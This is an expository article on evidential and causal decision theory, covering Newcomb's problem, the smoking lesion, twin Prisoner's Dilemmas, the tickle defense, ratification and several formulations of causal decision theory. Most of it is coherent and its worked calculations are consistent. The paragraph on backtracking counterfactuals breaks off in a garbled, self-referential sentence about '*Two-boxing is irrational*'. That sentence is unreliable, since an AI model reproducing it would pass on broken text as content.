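# Acting on correlations: evidential, causal and counterfactual dependence in decision theory

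## Newcomb's problem, correlated twins and three kinds of dependence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will come of her choice. The standard method is to calculate the expected value of each act open to her and choose the act with the highest. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if she does the act. Nearly everyone in the field accepts some form of this method, but they disagree about what "its probability if she does the act" means.

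An act can make an outcome more probable by helping to produce it, as studying helps a student pass an exam. An act can also be evidence of an outcome without helping to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this kind of correlation with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, you have some evidence that it will land heads again, although the first toss doesn't affect the next one. The bias is a common cause, an earlier factor that produces both results and so correlates them. Some human acts are correlated with good outcomes in the same way, so that people who do the act tend to get the outcome, but not by doing it. Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years about whether such a correlation is any reason to do the act.

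### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that started the debate, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers by publishing it in 1969. You see a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before you came in, someone with an excellent record of predicting such choices predicted yours. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both or decide by flipping a coin. You know all of this, and you care only about money.

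| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), spoke only of "enormous confidence" in her. For calculations, suppose that she is right 99 percent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

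We also need two terms. A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that obeys the rules of probability. A conditional probability is the credence you give to one thing on the assumption that another is true; formally, the probability of S given A is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A. Given that you take one box, your credence that the million is there should be 0.99. Given that you take both, it should be 0.01. If we put those conditional probabilities into the recipe, we get:

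One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by a mile. This is how evidential decision theory has you calculate.

But the predictor has already put the million in the box or left it out, and nothing you do now will change that. So perhaps you should compare the two acts using the same credence, p, that the million is there.

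One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is now better by exactly $1,000, whatever the value of p. This is the calculation used in causal decision theory. Here it gives the same answer as dominance, an older and simpler principle, which is that you should choose one option over another if it is better in every state of the world that your choice cannot affect.

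Two-boxers do not expect to get rich. Someone who is nearly sure that she will take both boxes should also be nearly sure that the opaque box is empty, so her p is about 0.01. She therefore values two-boxing at about $11,000 and one-boxing at about $10,000. Someone nearly sure that she will take one box has a p of about 0.99, and her figures are about $991,000 and $990,000. Both calculate that taking both boxes adds $1,000, but they differ enormously in how much they expect to find in the opaque box. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) includes Nozick's comments on the letters that readers sent to *Scientific American* after it ran a column on the problem. Nozick makes the same point there, insisting that a committed two-boxer believes she will leave with $1,000 and takes both boxes anyway. Of the first 148 readers to write in with an attempted solution, 89 favored taking only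 the opaque box and 37 favored taking both.

### How good does the predictor have to be?

Not very. Let a be her accuracy, the same for both choices. The conditional-probability calculation favors one box when

a × $1,000,000 > (1 − a) × $1,001,000 + a × $1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to $1,001,000 − a × $1,000,000. Moving the terms in a to the left gives a × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, so a must be greater than 0.5005. The two calculations therefore disagree once the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

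Lewis (1979) derived a general version in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. The average of the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and her accuracy for two-boxers must exceed a threshold of (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. She could be right about 60 percent of one-boxers and only 45 percent of two-boxers, and the conflict would remain. Equivalently, your credence in the million must be more than 0.001 higher if you one-box than if you two-box. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to you however many you already have. If the millionth dollar matters less than the first, r and the threshold both rise.

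Because the threshold is low, a weak correlation is enough, provided that the prize correlated with your choice is large compared with the guaranteed one. This answers the common complaint that nobody should care about a story with a near-infallible predictor.

### What dominance needs

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning applies only when the states of the world are independent of the acts. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she doesn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as settled in advance, when studying would change how likely each of them is.

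The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the whole dispute to the sense in which states must be independent of acts for dominance reasoning to apply. If the independence is probabilistic, learning which act you did must not change the probability of the state. Dominance then doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, because learning that you one-boxed makes it far more probable that the opaque box contains the million. If the independence is causal, your act must have no influence on the state. Dominance then applies, since your choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

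One-boxers can draw a table in which neither act dominates, by labelling its columns "she predicted correctly" and "she predicted incorrectly". Two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act is better in both. These states are also probabilistically independent of the acts, because her accuracy is 99 percent whichever act you choose. A two-boxer will reply that the table repeats the student's error, because the prediction already exists and so your choice settles whether it was correct. Each side can accuse the other of picking states that depend on the act, and each is right by its own standard of dependence.

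### A gene and a twin

Nozick thought he could make progress by looking at cases without a predictor. In one of them, a man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease, and if S was his father, the man carries the gene and will die of the disease too. The same gene gives people a tendency toward the scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer graduate school whether or not he has the disease. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the man should play baseball because choosing it would be a sign that T was his father. His father's identity was settled decades ago, and his choice of career can't change it.

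The better-known relative of this case is the smoking lesion. It borrows a story that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer was becoming public. They suggested that cigarettes might be harmless and that some people carry a gene that gives them both a desire to smoke and a high risk of cancer. The story was false, but suppose it were true and you knew it. You would rather smoke than not, whether or not you are going to get cancer, though you care much more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. Smoking would be evidence that you have the gene, but it would do you no harm. Many people who are drawn to one-boxing think that in this case you may as well smoke.

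Nozick concluded that a merely probabilistic link between act and state is not enough to set dominance aside; the act must influence the state. But he also warned that one cannot settle a hard case just by pointing to a similar easy one, because whatever makes the easy case easy might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who argues from the gene case to two-boxing therefore has to explain why Newcomb's problem seems harder, and the explanation must not give us a reason to choose differently there.

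Many people lean the other way in the remaining case, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis chose payoffs that bring out the likeness to Newcomb's problem. Each player can take $1,000 (defect) or leave it (cooperate), and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Each therefore gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction.

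Now suppose the players are psychological twins who think alike and know it. If one twin finds herself cooperating, she can conclude that the other is very probably cooperating too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lewis, as well as Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), with observing that each twin then faces a Newcomb problem. Lewis himself traces the twins example to Nozick.

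Lewis argued that the resemblance is no accident by stripping Newcomb's problem of everything inessential. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, so long as some process produces a result that could support one. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of you chooses in a replica of your situation. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation. Because the threshold is only 0.5005, she doesn't have to be a very good replica. Philosophers still dispute whether every Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, but the one between twins clearly has the essential features, and it needs no superhuman predictor.

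### Three ways for your twin's choice to depend on yours

Suppose that you and your twin both left the thousand where it was. Did her choice depend on yours?

Your twin's choice depends evidentially on yours. An outcome depends evidentially on an act when learning that the act is done changes the probability of the outcome, and what you did is strong evidence of what she did.

Your choice neither influences nor causes your twin's, because no signal passes between the rooms. Influence and token causation are easy to confuse. You influence an outcome if how you act makes a difference to whether it occurs. Token causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference with a window. Someone has already thrown a rock that will smash it. If you throw yours, it will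 knock the first rock aside and smash the window instead. Your throw would then cause the window to break, but you have no influence over whether it breaks, since it breaks whatever you do. On Gallow's reading, the "causal" in causal decision theory refers to influence.

That leaves counterfactual dependence: would she have chosen differently if you had? Here the answer turns on how one hears the question. You might reason that if you had taken the thousand, you would have been thinking differently beforehand, and so would she, and she would have taken hers. That is a backtracking counterfactual, which works back from a changed present to a changed past. We use these all the time. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a defense of one-boxing, has the example of *Two-boxing is irrational*|

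## The evidential case for acting on correlations

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave evidential decision theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Take an act A and a list of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. The value of the act is

V(A) = the sum, over every state S, of P(S given A) × V(A and S)

Here P(S given A) is the probability of state S given that you do act A, and V(A and S) is how good things are for you if you do A in S. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act with the highest V. The calculation that favored one box in Newcomb's problem used this formula.

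The formula also deals with the student who thought studying was pointless because she would either pass or fail. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns numbers to her case. If she doesn't study, passing is worth 5 to her and failing −2. If she does, she misses some fun, so passing is worth 1 and failing −8. She gives herself a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and 20 percent if she doesn't.

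Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study, and she can work that out without a theory of what it is for studying to cause a pass. This is a large part of the formula's appeal, because conditional probability has a one-line definition, while philosophers still argue about what causation is. Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. The formula also gives each act the same value however you divide up the states, as it does for both ways of labelling the columns in Newcomb's problem.

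The formula also gives acts the same kind of value as anything else you might learn. In *Decision*, a later book chapter, Jeffrey calls V "desirability" and applies it to any proposition. You can prefer sun tomorrow to rain even though you can't control the weather. Similarly, V(A) measures how glad you would be to learn that you were going to do A. Causalists have to say that a rational person sometimes knowingly does the less desirable of two things, which sounds odd. Lewis, a causalist, called the evidential theory simple, elegant and powerful, but rejected it because he thought it led to an irrational policy of "managing the news", in which you act to get good news about things you can't control.

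### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the standard example of managing the news. Suppose your credence that you have the lesion is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you abstain. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Smoking is worth 10 to you and cancer −100.

Smoke: 0.8 × (10 − 100) + 0.2 × 10 = −72 + 2 = −70

Abstain: 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

It seems you should abstain, even though you are certain that smoking will do you no harm. If you have the lesion, you get −90 by smoking and −100 by abstaining. If you don't have it, you get 10 by smoking and 0 by abstaining. Abstaining leaves you 10 worse off in both cases, and all you gain is a more optimistic estimate of your health. The calculation would be the same if smoking did cause cancer, because the only probabilities it uses are conditional ones.

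The correlation doesn't have to be this strong. Abstaining has the higher evidential expected utility whenever your credence in the lesion is more than 0.1 higher given that you smoke than given that you don't.

An evidentialist could simply accept this and give up cigarettes. Jeffrey and another philosopher, Ellery Eells, questioned the numbers instead.

### The tickle defense

They argue that 0.8 and 0.2 are the wrong credences for someone who has paid attention to how she feels. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge to smoke (the "tickle"), and she can notice whether she has that urge before she decides anything. Once she knows, the lesion and the act are no longer correlated (the urge "screens off" the lesion from the act), so smoking would give her no further evidence about the lesion.

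This is easier to see with a made-up population of 1,600 people, half of them smokers, in which the lesion affects smoking only through the urge.

| | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 630 of 700 | 90 of 100 |
| Don't feel the urge | 10 of 100 | 70 of 700 |
| Everyone | 640 of 800 | 160 of 800 |

The bottom row gives the original figures of 80 and 20 percent. But whether or not they smoke, 90 percent of people who feel the urge have the lesion, compared with 10 percent of those who don't feel it. So if you feel the urge, your credence in the lesion should be 0.9 whatever you decide. Smoking is then worth 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining −90. If you don't feel the urge, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10. Jeffrey's formula now favors smoking in both cases.

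Jeffrey works through a similar example based on the smoking-gene hypothesis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in the 1950s. With Jeffrey's probabilities, a smoker who doesn't know which version of the gene she has should put her chance of cancer at 9.3 percent if she continues and 2.5 percent if she quits. Quitting is better by 1.8 units. But continuing is better by 4.2 units if she learns that she has the bad version, and by 4.96 if she learns that she has the good one. So she prefers to quit only while she doesn't know which version she has, and she can see in advance that finding out would make her prefer to continue in either case.

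Not every common cause produces a feeling you can notice, so Eells proposed a more general version. He argued that a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best to her. If she knows what she believes and wants, she already has the relevant evidence. Philosophers call this knowledge of one's own attitudes a "metatickle".

### Causes that introspection misses

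Suppose that the lesion also weakens people's resolve, and that nobody can feel this. Suppose also that, among people with the urge, 95 percent of those who smoke have the lesion, compared with 80 percent of those who abstain. Noticing the urge has removed some of the correlation, but the remaining gap of 0.15 is more than 0.1, so the formula again gives abstaining the higher value, −80 compared with −85.

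Lewis made a general version of this objection, which Huttegger (2023) discusses. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Lewis granted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind can't face a Newcomb problem. But a less rational agent might be influenced by something other than her beliefs and desires, or might be unable to tell how strong they are, and Lewis thought decision theory should cover her too. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, as used by agents capable of following them. This is a reasonable way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help the smoker who can't detect her own weak resolve, and she is still advised to abstain.

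The problem is harder when the common cause works through deliberation itself. A lesion might produce no urge to smoke, but make people find a certain argument for smoking convincing. You can't tell whether you are one of them until you have thought the argument through, and by then you have nearly decided. You get this evidence while you are still deliberating, and it changes the values you are comparing.

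The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled this process for Newcomb's problem in 1982. In his model, you become more confident that you will do whichever act currently has the higher V. As you approach certainty about what you will do, the correlation between your act and the million fades. If you start out undecided, one-boxing has the higher V, so you become more confident that you will take one box. The correlation then weakens until your credence in the million is only 0.001 higher if you take one box than if you take both. That difference is worth exactly $1,000, so the acts tie. If you became any more confident, two-boxing would have the higher V and your confidence in one-boxing would fall again. You therefore remain almost sure, but never completely sure, that you will take one box. If you start out nearly certain that you will take both boxes, you end up taking both. Eells and Jeffrey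 had expected deliberation to lead to two-boxing, but in this model it often doesn't.

Huttegger changes one assumption by having the agent keep examining her own attitudes even when the acts are tied. The correlation continues to fade, two-boxing becomes the better act, and she takes both boxes even if she was leaning towards taking one at first. But this works only if self-examination eventually uncovers enough of the evidence. It may not if she believes the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she can't find out herself. Huttegger concedes that such a belief needn't be irrational, although someone who holds it thinks hidden factors help determine what she does.

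Newcomb's problem gives you reason to believe that your choice is still evidence about the prediction after you notice which way you are leaning. Suppose you are leaning toward taking both boxes. If the predictor went only by people's leanings, she has already left the opaque box empty, and resisting the leaning would not be evidence that it contains a million. But in the story she is good at predicting what people do, including people who resist their leanings. If she is even slightly better than chance at telling who will resist, your choice is still evidence. One-boxing then has the higher expected value if the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

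The tickle defense is not an argument for one-boxing. Where it succeeds, it removes the correlation, so evidential decision theory recommends the same act as causal decision theory. This is how it defends Jeffrey's formula against the smoking case.

### Ratification

At one stage Jeffrey accepted that you should take both boxes, and in 1983 he proposed a further test called ratifiability. Suppose you have made a final decision but haven't yet carried it out. Your decision is ratifiable if the act you decided on still has the highest V given your credences at that point.

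If you have decided on one box, you are 99 percent sure that it contains the million. You then consider what would happen if your hand slipped and you took both. If the predictor foresaw your decision but not the slip, the million is just as likely to be there, and you would get $1,000 more. One-boxing therefore fails the test. If you have decided on both boxes, you are 99 percent sure that the opaque one is empty. Slipping and taking only that box would lose you $1,000, so two-boxing passes.

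The test gives this result only if your decision screens off the prediction from your act. If the predictor can also foresee slips, where you do something other than what you decided, your act may still be evidence about the prediction after you have decided, and one-boxing can pass. Jeffrey later acknowledged that ratifiability failed in certain cases. The philosopher James Joyce raises a different objection in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce, 2006), arguing that the ratification arguments that do work presuppose causal decision theory.

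By the time he wrote *Decision*, Jeffrey had come to doubt that Newcomb problems are decisions at all, because the agent knows too much. Suppose you are sure that the opaque box is empty for 99 percent of people who take both boxes and for 1 percent of people who take one. Suppose you are also sure that 99 percent of people who face an empty box take both. These figures are consistent only if half of all people take both boxes. If you apply them to yourself, your credence that you will take both has to be 0.5. But deliberation is supposed to move that credence toward 0 or 1, so at least one of the figures has to change as you make up your mind.

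Jeffrey says that in ordinary decisions, the probability of the outcome given the act stays constant while you deliberate. In a Newcomb problem, the probabilities given the hidden common cause stay constant instead, so the correlation between act and outcome changes as you learn about yourself. Jeffrey concluded that a smoker who believes in Fisher's gene is really trying to find out how her mind is already made up. He compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's endless staircase, in which each step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

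Joyce replies that Jeffrey underestimates what a deliberating agent can do. The agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so by making up her mind she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. Joyce concludes that the agent can see herself as choosing freely, and that Newcomb problems are therefore real decisions and counterexamples to Jeffrey's formula. Even if Joyce is wrong, Jeffrey's position is uncomfortable for a committed one-boxer, who also needs Newcomb's problem to be a real choice.

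### Price's dilemma for causalists

So far, both sides have taken the causal facts for granted and argued about whether to act on them. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that we can understand causation only from the point of view of someone deciding what to do. Very roughly, A causes B if doing A would be a sensible way to get B for someone who wanted B. If this is right, we can't first establish the causal facts and then use them to work out what is sensible.

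Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develop the argument with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man discovers that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He does this for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to continue. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence per "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. The letter is already in the envelope, so a causalist will presumably tell him to keep quiet and save his money.

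But the causalist has to explain how she knows that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the envelope to be free of bills. She might rely on a criterion that doesn't mention rational action, such as the principle that causes never come after their effects. She then has to explain why the man should care about this principle when he has found a reliable way of avoiding bills. Or she might agree with Price that what counts as a cause depends on what it is rational to do. She then has to work out whether to say "Click!" before she knows whether saying it is a cause, and causal decision theory can't help her do that.

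The causalist can reply that if the man had kept quiet, the envelope would have contained the same letter, and he would have been tuppence richer. Price and Liu answer that this counterfactual is just as disputed as the causal claim. A one-boxer can insist that if you had taken both boxes, the predictor would have left the opaque one empty. If the causalist says that we must hold the past fixed when evaluating counterfactuals, she must again explain why that rule should govern our choices.

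None of this means that you should act on every correlation. Price and Liu agree that giving up cigarettes is pointless if Fisher was right. Someone who would otherwise have smoked, and who quits specifically to lower her chance of cancer, has the gene just as often as any smoker. Her reason for quitting screens off the correlation. People who take one box specifically to get the million, on the other hand, do usually get it. This is a candidate for what Nozick said we needed, a difference between the gene case and Newcomb's problem that could justify different choices. (Whether the one-boxers' riches show that they chose well is a separate argument.)

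Price also compares causation with chance. Suppose you know that a coin is fair, but a reliable crystal ball shows you that it will land tails. Lewis thought you should trust the crystal ball, even though the chance of tails is one half. In his view, your confidence should normally match your beliefs about chance, but unusual evidence can override them. The philosopher Ned Hall prefers to say that the chance itself is unusual in such a case, so your confidence should still match it. Price extends Hall's suggestion to causation. He proposes that causation itself is strange in Newcomb problems, and that causal dependence matches evidential dependence there. He sides with causalists in realistic cases and with evidentialists in "supernatural" ones like the standard Newcomb problem.

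Causalists can try to meet the demand for a justification, for example by proposing a test that doesn't rely on the direction of time and that an agent has good reason to care about. Suppose the man tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to say "Click!". If bills keep arriving on the silent days and never on the others, then saying it seems to make a difference, and a causalist can happily pay the tuppence. If the pattern disappears, something else was probably producing both his clicks and his luck. Price and Liu answer any proposal of this kind by imagining a reliable correlation that fails the test but still looks useful. Newcomb's problem contains such a correlation. The predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who flips a coin, so the correlation holds only for people who choose deliberately.

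Another reply is that the evidential comparison is bound to mislead you. *Egan and Agents*, a paper that proposes a revised evidential theory, points out that you have to treat both options as evidence, although you will take only one. If you have the lesion, imagining that you abstain makes you less confident that you have it. If you don't, imagining that you smoke makes you more confident that you do. So you know in advance that one of the two options provides misleading evidence. The paper's remedy is to give the lesion the same credence conditional on smoking as on abstaining, which favours smoking. This assumes that your choice makes no difference to whether you have the lesion. Nobody disputes that assumption, but Price disputes the equivalent claim about the million.

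The dilemma puts the burden of proof on causalists but doesn't show that they are wrong. Its weak point is the option of letting rational action settle what counts as a cause. Price and Liu say that the only available account of rational action will then "presumably" be the evidentialist's, but a causalist could start from judgments about particular cases. Price and Liu themselves share the causalist's judgment about the smoker.

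### Horwich, Ahmed and a button

Paul Horwich, another critic of causal decision theory, thinks familiar examples can't settle the matter, because evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same acts in normal circumstances. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich (1985) rejects the causal theory on the more general grounds that it is relatively complex, has an arbitrary bias about time, and separates what you ought to do from what you ought to hope for. A causalist facing Newcomb's problem should take both boxes while hoping to find herself taking only one.

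Horwich's remaining objection is that causal decision theory implies that in some situations everything you could do is irrational. The usual example is a man who knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. As soon as he settles on Damascus, he has reason to think he would be safer in Aleppo, and vice versa.

Andy Egan's psychopath button, which *Egan and Agents* discusses, is a more direct challenge to causal decision theory. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. He currently thinks he probably isn't one. Causal decision theory seems to require him to use that credence, in which case he should press. But if he takes into account that pressing would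 be evidence that he is a psychopath, he shouldn't, and most people agree with Egan that this is the right answer.

The button case shows that it can be a mistake to ignore the evidence your own act would give you, but it doesn't follow that you should take one box. If Paul presses, he learns that pressing will probably kill him, which is news about what his act causes. A one-boxer learns that she is probably in a world with a million in the box, but taking one box did nothing to put it there. Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, argues that causalists should distinguish news that you are in a good world from news about what your act causes.

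Huttegger lists Arif Ahmed among the contemporary philosophers who lean toward evidentialism, citing his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Huttegger also says that Ahmed criticizes the assumptions behind the tickle defense, so Ahmed's evidentialism doesn't depend on Eells's and Jeffrey's way of reconciling evidential and causal decision theory. Ahmed has also challenged causalists with cases involving bets on the past and the laws of nature in a deterministic world.

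## The causal case for ignoring correlations you do not cause

Causal decision theorists hold that deliberation is about what you can affect, an idea that Skyrms traced back to Aristotle. When you decide whether to leave the thousand dollars, your twin's choice is part of your situation. You care about it a great deal, but you cannot change it, so on this view it gives you no reason to leave the money. Lewis objected to managing the news because the news is about "matters which you have no control over".

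Gallow, in the paper on managing the news, shows how little of Jeffrey's formula has to change. Split each state of the world into K, everything outside your influence, and C, everything your act may influence. V(A) is then the sum, over every K and C, of

P(K given A) × P(C given K and A) × V(A, K and C)

P(C given K and A) represents what your act would help to bring about. Your act may also be evidence about the world you are already in, which P(K given A) takes into account. Causal decision theorists replace P(K given A) with P(K), your credence in K before you suppose anything about what you will do. They call the result U(A) and say you should choose the act with the highest U.

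In the smoking lesion, K is whether you have the lesion. If your credence that you have it is q, smoking is worth q × (−90) + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 100q. Abstaining is worth −100q, so smoking is better by 10 whatever q is.

A missing correlation can mislead you too. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, imagines a gene that makes people smoke and also protects them from lung cancer, while smoking itself raises everyone's risk. Suppose that 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of abstainers have the gene, with these risks of cancer:

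| | With the gene | Without the gene | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Abstainers | 10% | 60% | 50% |

Smoking adds 30 percentage points to your risk of cancer whether or not you have the gene, yet smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often. If you go by the overall figures, you will see no reason to quit. A causalist assigns the same probability to having the gene whether she smokes or quits, so she counts the 30-point increase in risk and quits. An evidentialist can appeal to the tickle defense again, because a smoker who can tell from her urges whether she has the gene will also count the increase. If she can't tell, the evidential formula favors smoking, which in this case harms her.

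### Four ways of writing the theory down

The founders of causal decision theory formulated this idea in several ways. Their versions differ mainly over how definite the facts are about what would happen if you acted.

In a letter to Lewis in 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability in the formula with the probability of a conditional. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, developed the suggestion. For each act, you ask what would happen if you did it:

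U(A) = the sum, over every S, of P(if you did A, S would obtain) × V(A and S)

On Stalnaker's account, "if you did A, S would hold" is true when S holds in the possible world most like ours in which you do A. Causal decision theory needs a reading of these counterfactuals that doesn't backtrack, or reason from an act to what must have been true beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone at the edge of a cliff who would never jump without a parachute. She could reason by backtracking that if she jumped, she would be wearing one, but that would be a terrible way to decide whether to jump.

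On the reading the theory needs, "if you took one box, the million would be there" is true exactly when the million is already there. Your credence in that conditional is p, and so is your credence in the matching one for taking both boxes. The formula therefore gives the earlier calculation, which favored two-boxing by $1,000. It gives the same difference for the one-boxer's table, whose columns were "she predicted correctly" and "she predicted incorrectly". If you took both boxes, her prediction would be correct exactly when she predicted two boxes, which has probability 1 − p, so two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $1,001,000. If you took one box, her prediction would be correct exactly when she predicted one box, which has probability p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, still $1,000 less.

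Stalnaker's formula requires each act to have a definite outcome that would result from it. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you buy it, you will lose either $99 or $100. But there may be no fact about how the coin would land if you bought the ticket. In that case, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, so both get probability zero. The formula then values the ticket at zero, and buying it looks no worse than keeping your money.

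Skyrms avoided this by using the split between K and C. K, a full description of the factors outside your influence, is supposed to fix the chance of each outcome when combined with your act. For the ticket, K includes the fact that the coin is fair, so you have an even chance of losing $99 or $100, and buying is worth −$99.50. Because Skyrms found ordinary counterfactuals too ambiguous, he preferred to start by assuming that we can sort the factors we influence from those we don't.

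Lewis used what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. His formula is

U(A) = the sum, over every dependency hypothesis K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two hypotheses about how your payoff depends on your act. On one, you get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. On the other, you get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. You weight them by your plain credence in each, without conditioning on your act, because you can't influence which is true. Lewis had a short proof that you can't. If you could, a full statement of what depends on your act would have to include that influence, and this fuller statement would be true whatever you did. So you would have no influence over it.

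If you divided the states by how much money you leave with, each state would already settle how well you do, so every act would get the same value and the formula would be useless. Dependency hypotheses avoid this because they leave open what you will do and what you will get.

Lewis thought there needn't be a fact about how a coin would land if it were tossed, but he assumed there was a fact about what its chance of landing heads would be. He had misgivings about that assumption, and Joyce rejects it with an example. Suppose you had one more child than you ever actually have. What is the chance that she would become a dentist? Joyce thinks there is no answer.

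Joyce and the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel use a method called imaging, which doesn't need definite chances. You take each possible world and move its probability to the world, or worlds, that would obtain if you did the act. Suppose you are undecided in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Here are your credences, with the results of conditioning and imaging on taking one box:

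| World | Your credence | Conditioned | Imaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, no million | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, no million | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

When you condition on taking one box, you discard the two worlds in which you take both and scale up the probabilities of the rest. This removes most of the probability of there being no million, so the million looks very likely. When you image on taking one box, you move the probability of each two-boxing world to the world that would result if you took one box instead. If you take both boxes and there is no million, taking one box instead would leave you with nothing, so that world's 0.495 moves to the world with one box and no million. Your credence in the million stays at 0.5 whether you image on one-boxing or two-boxing, so one-boxing has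 an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

Conditioning and imaging are both supposition functions, rules that turn your credences into the ones you should use when you suppose that you do a given act. Much of the dispute between evidentialists and causalists is about which rule to use when choosing.

In the paper on counterfactual decision theory, Gallow works out when the causal formulas agree. If there is always a definite outcome that would result from each act, and outcomes include everything you care about, the formulas all give the same values. If only the chances are definite, Stalnaker's formula can fail, as it does with the ticket. The other formulas still agree if imaging follows the chances and you have no unusual evidence about the future, such as Price's crystal ball. If the chances are indefinite too, imaging can still apply.

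Brad Armendt, who gave causal decision theory a formal foundation, regards these versions as very alike in spirit but thinks their differences matter philosophically. One difference is that Lewis still conditions on the act when he calculates its value under each dependency hypothesis, so he still treats the agent partly as someone who produces evidence. In *The faulty signal problem*, Listwa (2018) describes a case in which this makes Lewis's theory diverge from Sobel's, and argues that a genuinely causal theory needs imaging. But every version favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

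### Cutting the arrow

Some causalists prefer to avoid counterfactuals. Eells complained that a suitable theory of counterfactuals might give the right advice about smoking for the wrong reason, and Stern agrees. Most people have no view about what makes a counterfactual true. If they think you may as well smoke, their reason is that smoking doesn't change your genes. Stern therefore builds causal decision theory on causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In the graph for the smoking lesion, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer.

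The arrows in a causal graph have to stand for influence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also draws Newcomb's problem as an ordinary probabilistic network, with an arrow from the decision to the prediction to represent their association. That arrow would be a mistake in a causal graph, because the decision doesn't affect the prediction.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts an equation behind each part of the graph. If smoking has no effect on cancer, the equations for the smoking lesion are:

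Lesion := f

Smoking := g(lesion, other factors)

Cancer := h(lesion, other factors)

Utility := k(smoking, cancer, other factors)

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, but not the reverse. The functions can take any form. In this model, an "agent" is one complete set of values for the background and other factors, and a population is a probability distribution over those sets.

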